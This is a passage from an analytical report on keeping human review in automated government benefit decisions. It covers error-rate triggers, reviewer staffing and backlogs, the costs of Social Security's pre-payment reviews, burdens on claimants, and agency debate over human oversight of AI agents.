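With this rule, an agency whose error rate has stayed at 1% would still get a false alarm about every eight months at the 20% stage and every two or three years at the 5% stage. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation before any return to full review. Someone reads the errors to see whether they have a common cause, and auditors draw another 500 cases from decisions already made, which is much faster than waiting for the next monthly batch. Two consecutive batches would both reach ten errors by chance only about once in 1,000 times. If the second batch also reaches ten, or the errors clearly share a cause, the agency should return to full review.

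### Triggers for restoring full review

An agency can foresee many problems and restore full review before an audit finds any errors. When it sets the criteria for ending full review, it should also write down what would require restoring it and name the person who must act.

One trigger for returning to full review is a change in the data or the software. Robodebt's system sometimes failed to match two versions of an employer's name and counted the same wages twice. If the tax office changed how it recorded employers' names, a system that had worked well could suddenly start making this mistake. After such a change, staff can check every case until a few complete batches contain no errors.

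Another reason to bring back full review is a new population. MiDAS processed cases from years before its launch, and Robodebt began with three financial years but eventually covered eight. Full review needs to return only for the new cases, while the familiar ones stay at 5%. A large increase in volume should also count as a new population, because an agency handling far more cases has usually started to include people it used to leave alone.

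#### Successful appeals

A jump in successful appeals is also a good reason to restore full review. If an agency normally loses 20 appeals a month, it will lose 32 or more by chance in less than 1% of months, so 32 would be a reasonable trigger. The agency should track the number lost as well as the percentage, since the percentage can stay flat while both appeals and errors double.

However, appeals are a late and incomplete signal. Only about 7% of Michigan's fraud cases from this period were resolved through appeals. Among the other 93%, the agency's review eventually reversed about 70% of the findings. Appeals could take a long time to rise, so this trigger can only supplement the audit.

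One successful appeal may be enough reason to stop using an unlawful rule. Members of Australia's administrative tribunal repeatedly set aside Robodebts because averaging income could not by itself prove a debt. DHS recalculated those people's debts but kept averaging everyone else's income, barnoldlaw reports. DHS did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so few outsiders knew about them. The royal commission recommended a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal decisions. When a tribunal rejects the rule itself, the agency should stop using the rule until it has legal advice, because staff doing full review would only be approving more unlawful decisions.

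#### Reports from staff

Front-line staff often notice a fault before it shows up in the statistics. In early 2016, months before the online launch, a DHS compliance officer raised concerns that the new process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. She told her supervisor, a help desk and her directors, and later wrote to the head of the department. An agency could require a formal investigation whenever three employees report the same fault in a month. Such a rule would cost little, and it would have given the officer a way to get her concerns past managers who had savings targets to meet.

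#### What happens after a trigger

An agency needs trained reviewers to restore full review. DHS had planned to minimise staff involvement, and when its online system failed, it had to hire many short-term contract workers to handle enquiries. New staff would have trouble reviewing 10,000 unfamiliar cases a month. An agency without enough trained reviewers can suspend the harmful decisions instead. A five-year-old debt can wait another three months, but an applicant for a first payment can't wait that long, so the agency might pay them provisionally and check the application later.

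The agency must also recheck the decisions it made before the alarm, going back at least to the last clean batch. At the 5% stage this could mean 10,000 cases or more, so its records should show which version of the system and which data produced each decision. Michigan took until August 2017 to finish reviewing fraud findings that dated back to October 2013. During such a review, the agency should stop collecting the debts in question, because anyone who pays a wrongful debt has to wait for a refund.

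## What review costs and who pays

Keeping enough trained reviewers to restore full review is expensive, and so is the ordinary review that continues after a pilot. Agencies pay for salaries and training, and review slows their work. The people under review have to wait, answer questions and sometimes let officials into their homes. These burdens don't appear in an agency's budget.

### Five hundred cases a week

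Suppose a model flags 500 cases a week and each review takes 45 minutes. Reviewing them all takes 375 hours a week. If a reviewer has 30 productive hours a week after meetings, training and leave, the agency needs 12.5 reviewers.

Flagged cases then rise by 10%, to 550 a week, but the number of staff stays the same. The team completes 500 reviews a week, so the backlog grows by 50 cases a week and reaches 2,600 after a year. A new case then waits about five weeks before anyone opens it.

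Another 1.25 reviewers would have prevented the backlog, and clearing it within a year would take a further 1.25. Without new staff, reviews have to be shorter. At 41 minutes each, the team can keep up with new cases, but the backlog stays at 2,600. To clear that within a year too, the team has to complete 600 reviews a week, at 37.5 minutes each.

When an office hires reviewers late, its backlog grows while they train. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes an appeals office at the US Social Security Administration that cut the time trainees took to become fully productive from 18 months to five. In the paper's example, the backlog would grow by about 1,100 cases during five months of training and by 3,900 during 18.

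Losing experienced staff can also reduce a whole organisation's output. State agencies make the first decision on US disability claims, under SSA's rules. NOSSCR's *SSA’s OIG Releases Report on Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times* (2025) summarises an inspector general's findings that the agencies' output per worker fell by 21% between the 2019 and 2023 fiscal years, while the average processing time rose from 121 to 219 days. The agencies lost many of their trained examiners in the same period, although the pandemic presumably contributed to the slowdown too. Replacing examiners is slow. The agencies' directors told the Social Security Advisory Board (2025) that the job takes "soft" skills that are hard to find among applicants, as well as knowledge of the rules.

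### How a review becomes a signature

If the average time per case is cut from 45 minutes to 37.5, reviewers under pressure are more likely to keep the full 45 minutes for cases that look difficult and sign the rest quickly than to spend slightly less time on every case, which might do little harm. If a quick signature takes five minutes, the team can complete its 600 cases by reviewing about 487 properly and signing the other 113. The average is still 37.5 minutes, so a manager who watches only the average won't notice that almost one case in five got no real review. Most of the 113 will probably be cases where the reviewer accepted the system's output, because an override takes longer to justify.

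Since 2007, SSA has expected each judge who hears disability appeals to issue 500 to 700 decisions a year, even though case files have grown, according to GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021). BenefitsPRO's *Judges sue Social Security over case quotas* (2013) reports that the judges' union sued over the target, alleging that, to clear cases faster, judges sometimes awarded benefits they might otherwise have denied. Randall Frye, the union's president, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that he couldn't name a judge who had done this. But judges had told the union that they were not reviewing all the evidence, which is a more believable account of how standards slip. The appeals court in *Association of Administrative, et al v. Carolyn Colvin* (2015) accepted that, beyond some point, a higher quota leads people to spend less time on each task.

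Shumway and Wilson (2022), in *Workplace disruptions, judge caseloads, and judge decisions*, measured how a heavier caseload affects decisions. When a judge retired, the remaining judges issued 5% more decisions for six months, and the share in claimants' favour fell by 1%. The researchers estimate that 16,600 people missed out on benefits as a result. The lawsuit alleged the opposite effect, so an agency with a growing caseload should watch for errors in both directions. These judges had no algorithm advising them, whereas a reviewer who is shown a recommendation has an easier shortcut, which is to accept it.

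An agency that can't hire more reviewers should review fewer cases and give each one enough time, starting with those where a review prevents the most harm. In the example, the team could give 500 of the 550 cases the full 45 minutes and openly record the other 50 as unreviewed. This is acceptable only if those 50 people don't lose anything in the meantime.

### Social Security's checks before payment

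Few agencies publish what their reviews cost and achieve. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has to, because the law requires it to check many disability awards before it pays them. Human examiners at state agencies make these decisions, but a model helps choose which awards to check.

The Social Security Act requires the Social Security Administration (SSA) to review at least half of the states' awards of disability insurance and, as far as feasible, to choose those "most likely to be incorrect" (SSA, *Disability Determinations*). A similar rule covers adults who get Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a benefit for people with little money. SSA uses a predictive model to draw a random sample from the awards most likely to be wrong (SSA, *Types of Federal Quality Reviews*, 2026). If a reviewer finds a serious deficiency, SSA returns the case to the state for correction.

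The figures below come from the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* for fiscal year 2024 and from the 2023 and 2022 editions. They include a few thousand reviews of decisions to continue existing benefits. The last four rows are wholly or partly estimates.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
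| Reviews | 325,291 | 323,463 | 358,171 |
| Cases returned to the state | 15,204 | 13,622 | 14,687 |
| Decisions reversed | 6,412 | 5,480 | 5,732 |
| Still reversed after all appeals | 3,671 | 3,107 | 3,156 |
| Cost, including appeals | $72 million | $68 million | $74 million |
| Lifetime savings | $975 million | $824 million | $919 million |

A review costs around $200, including the appeals that follow, and a lasting reversal saves about $290,000 in benefits and health care over the person's lifetime. In 2024 one review in 113 led to a lasting reversal, so SSA expects to save about $12 for every dollar it spent.

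Between 2023 and 2024, the number of awards rose by 10%, the same increase as in the example. SSA reviewed 11% more cases and spent roughly that much more on reviewing them. The law probably helps by fixing the share of awards SSA must check, so SSA can't respond to a heavier load by checking a smaller share. But the law doesn't set a standard for how thorough each check must be.

The average return also combines very different returns for different benefits. In 2024, reviews of disability insurance awards saved $14 per dollar spent, while reviews of SSI-only awards saved $3.30.

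Better targeting can raise these returns, but each review then takes more staff time. GAO's *Social Security* (1990) found that SSA's reviews in 1988 had saved about $69 million but corrected only 10.5% of the wrong awards. Choosing the most error-prone cases would have saved another $32 million. Those cases would have taken longer and needed more medical staff, and SSA already had too few medical staff for the cases it had selected. If a better model raised the average review in the example from 45 minutes to 55, the agency would need 15.3 reviewers for the same 500 cases.

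#### What the savings leave out

The Social Security Administration's (SSA's) calculation leaves out wrongful denials. The 50% rule covers only awards. Reviews of denials are optional, though SSA does some using a similar model. States must correct the mistakes SSA finds in these reviews, but the mistakes don't count against their accuracy scores. SSA publishes data on how many of the denials it reviews become awards.

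If an agency judged its reviews only by the money they saved, correcting a wrongful denial would count as a loss of perhaps $290,000, and the agency would never check a denial. That measure leaves out the value of the benefit to a disabled person who can't work.

Wrongful denials may be more common than wrongful awards. *How Large are the Classification Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process?* used survey answers from people who had applied between 1992 and 1996 to estimate that about 20% of those who eventually got benefits were not disabled, while about 60% of those refused were disabled. The estimates assume that people describe their own health accurately on average. If applicants exaggerate their health problems after a refusal, the 60% is too high, but denials would still be worth checking unless the true figure were far lower.

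The savings also leave out the months that people spend without the money before they win an award back on appeal, although SSA does count the $14 million that the appeals cost the government. SSA expects appeals to undo about 45% of the reversals, which is nearly 2,600 people for 2024. A successful appeal does not always mean that the reviewer was wrong, because the claimant's health may have deteriorated or new evidence may have arrived.

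Reviews can also affect the cases that SSA doesn't select. SSA believes its feedback makes examiners more thorough, but it doesn't count this benefit in the savings. However, an examiner who knows that SSA checks half of all awards and far fewer denials has a reason to deny a doubtful claim. The reports give no estimate of either effect.

### What the people under review pay

SSA upheld about 352,000 of the decisions it reviewed in 2024, and most of the people affected were waiting for a first payment. If the review delayed each person's payment by a week, and that cost them $50 in late fees and borrowing, the total would be $17.6 million, almost a quarter of what SSA spent. The Social Security Advisory Board's *SSAB Releases 2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that the time between approval and payment has grown over the past decade, though the reviews are only one possible reason.

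Appeals take much longer. Glaze and colleagues report that most disability claimants who appealed between 2008 and 2019 waited over a year, and that nearly 110,000 applicants died before getting a final decision. Many were seriously ill, so the delay did not necessarily cause their deaths, but they may have gone without money they were owed. Waits have since become shorter. The Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* reports that hearing waits averaged 265 days in the 2025 fiscal year, the lowest in two decades.

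A review can take more of the claimant's time than the reviewer's. If each of the 500 people flagged every week spends three hours finding documents and answering questions, they spend 1,500 hours in total, four times as many as the agency's staff spend on the reviews. If only one flag in five is right, wrongly flagged people spend 1,200 of those hours.

Some of this work is avoidable. Claimants often have to send the same payslips twice because the second official can't see what the first one received. Even when the second reviewer should not know the first reviewer's conclusion, they can still read the documents and interview notes, so the need for independent review doesn't justify asking for everything again.

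Home visits are the most intrusive form of review. A visit from Amsterdam's welfare investigators or New York's child-protection staff may take an official an hour, but a family may worry about it for weeks, and a child may have to answer a stranger's questions about their parents. Reviewers should first check the records the agency already holds, then telephone, and visit only if a visit could change the decision. Child-protection staff will need to visit more often than welfare investigators, because a file can't show whether a child is safe at home today.

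Agencies can also use models to spare people the heavier forms of review. The Social Security Administration (SSA) must periodically check whether people on disability benefits are still disabled. SSA (2012) describes models that use a person's age, type of impairment, time on benefits and number of earlier full reviews to decide who gets a full medical review and who gets a short questionnaire by post. SSA says this saves money and is less of a burden on the people concerned. The law also forbids SSA to start these reviews solely because someone has begun to work, if that person has been on disability insurance for at least 24 months. Without that rule, the prospect of a review could discourage people from trying a job.

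The backlog of these periodic reviews had passed 900,000 by the 2014 fiscal year, according to GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2016). It cost the government money because some people kept benefits they no longer qualified for. When checks before payment are backlogged, applicants instead have to wait for money they need. Managers may tolerate this second kind of backlog for longer because it does no immediate damage to the agency's budget.

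### Agencies that say they can't afford a reviewer

On 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" and said "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). USDA had lost 21% of its workforce in 2025, according to *Under Trump, the Department of Agriculture Has Ditched Conservation and Climate Efforts* (Gustin and Aldhous, 2026).

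Rojas was talking about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, not about decisions on food benefits, which USDA also oversees. He wants agents to do the work and report back to staff. He would let them run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had analysed its networks, isolated the exposed parts and monitored continuously. He also called for more regulation of AI.

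Officials from other agencies at the same event described different approaches:

- Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection supports keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, in that the person who hands it over is still responsible.
- The National Institutes of Health is building the means to apply its policies and its data and spending controls whenever it deploys AI.
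- The National Nuclear Security Administration allows only specific models and monitors them continuously.
- The Library of Congress tries out tools in a supervised test environment, and the State Department trains new diplomats in how they may and may not use AI.

These are sensible ways to run an IT department, but most of them would do little for someone whose benefit claim a system wrongly refuses. Restricting an agent's privileges limits the damage it can do to a network, but an agent with permission to decide claims could refuse a thousand eligible people without exceeding its privileges, and network monitoring would show nothing unusual. A benefits agency could apply Rojas's principle of minimal privileges more usefully by letting the system approve claims but not refuse them, although people whose claims it didn't approve would wait longer for a decision if there were too few staff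 to review them.

Reviewers are in short supply. If the agency in the example lost 21% of its reviewers, it could complete only 395 reviews a week, and with 500 cases still arriving each week, the backlog would reach about 5,500 in a year. But 395 reviews are still far better than none, so a cut of this size is a better reason to choose cases more carefully or automate fewer decisions than to give up human review altogether.

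### Better rules or more reviewers

The agency might do more good by spending some of the review money on preventing errors. Suppose 100 of the 500 weekly flags arise because the system matches people with out-of-date payroll records. Reviewing those 100 takes 75 hours a week, the work of 2.5 people. If each reviewer costs $80,000 a year, a $200,000 repair to the data pays for itself in a year. It also spares 100 people a week from having to prove they left a job long ago.

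Some of the best evidence for this approach comes from SSA's appeals office. Staff there recorded on an electronic form why they sent cases back, and the office mapped the reasons to see which policies caused the most mistakes. It found that nearly all the errors were inadvertent, mostly because people had taken shortcuts through complicated rules. The office rewrote guidance, trained staff on the common mistakes and later introduced Insight, software that checks draft decisions for about 30 possible problems.

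Cases completed per staff member rose from 94 in fiscal year 2009 to 161 in 2017, while the office devoted roughly 6% of its staff to longer-term analysis. The office also set numerical performance targets during this period, so better rules and training can't account for the whole increase. Glaze and Ray, two of the chapter's four authors, worked on these changes at SSA and acknowledge that formal evaluations of Insight have been limited.

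Training can also change many decisions at once. NBER's *Appellate Judges and the Declining Rate of SSDI Approvals* describes research that attributes part of a fall in approvals after 2008 to a training programme for judges. Whether this was an improvement depends on how many of the lost approvals would have been mistakes.

The main objection to relying on better rules and data is that some errors show only when someone examines an individual case. GAO's *Social Security* (1989) found that judges had reversed over 60% of the state denials they heard on appeal in 1986. The judges questioned claimants at length and concluded that the claimants could do less than the state had thought. For example, a claimant's file may record that she can lift ten kilograms but not that she then has to lie down for an hour.

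New evidence explains some of these reversals. In an analysis from the early 1980s, when the Social Security Administration removed everything claimants had added to their files after the state's final decision, the share of cases in which judges awarded benefits fell from 46% to 31%. So about a third of the awards depended on evidence the state never had. Better rules would not have supplied that evidence, but better data collection might have, if someone had known what to ask for.

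Agencies need to pay for both individual reviews and better rules, because the reviews also show which rules to fix. SSA's appeals office could map its errors only because staff had read the cases and recorded what was wrong. It makes sense to fix the common causes of error first, then use the time saved for cases where a conversation could change the result. GAO suggested in 1989 that states interview some claimants face to face before deciding. An interview costs more than reading a file, but it could spare the claimant months of waiting for an appeal.
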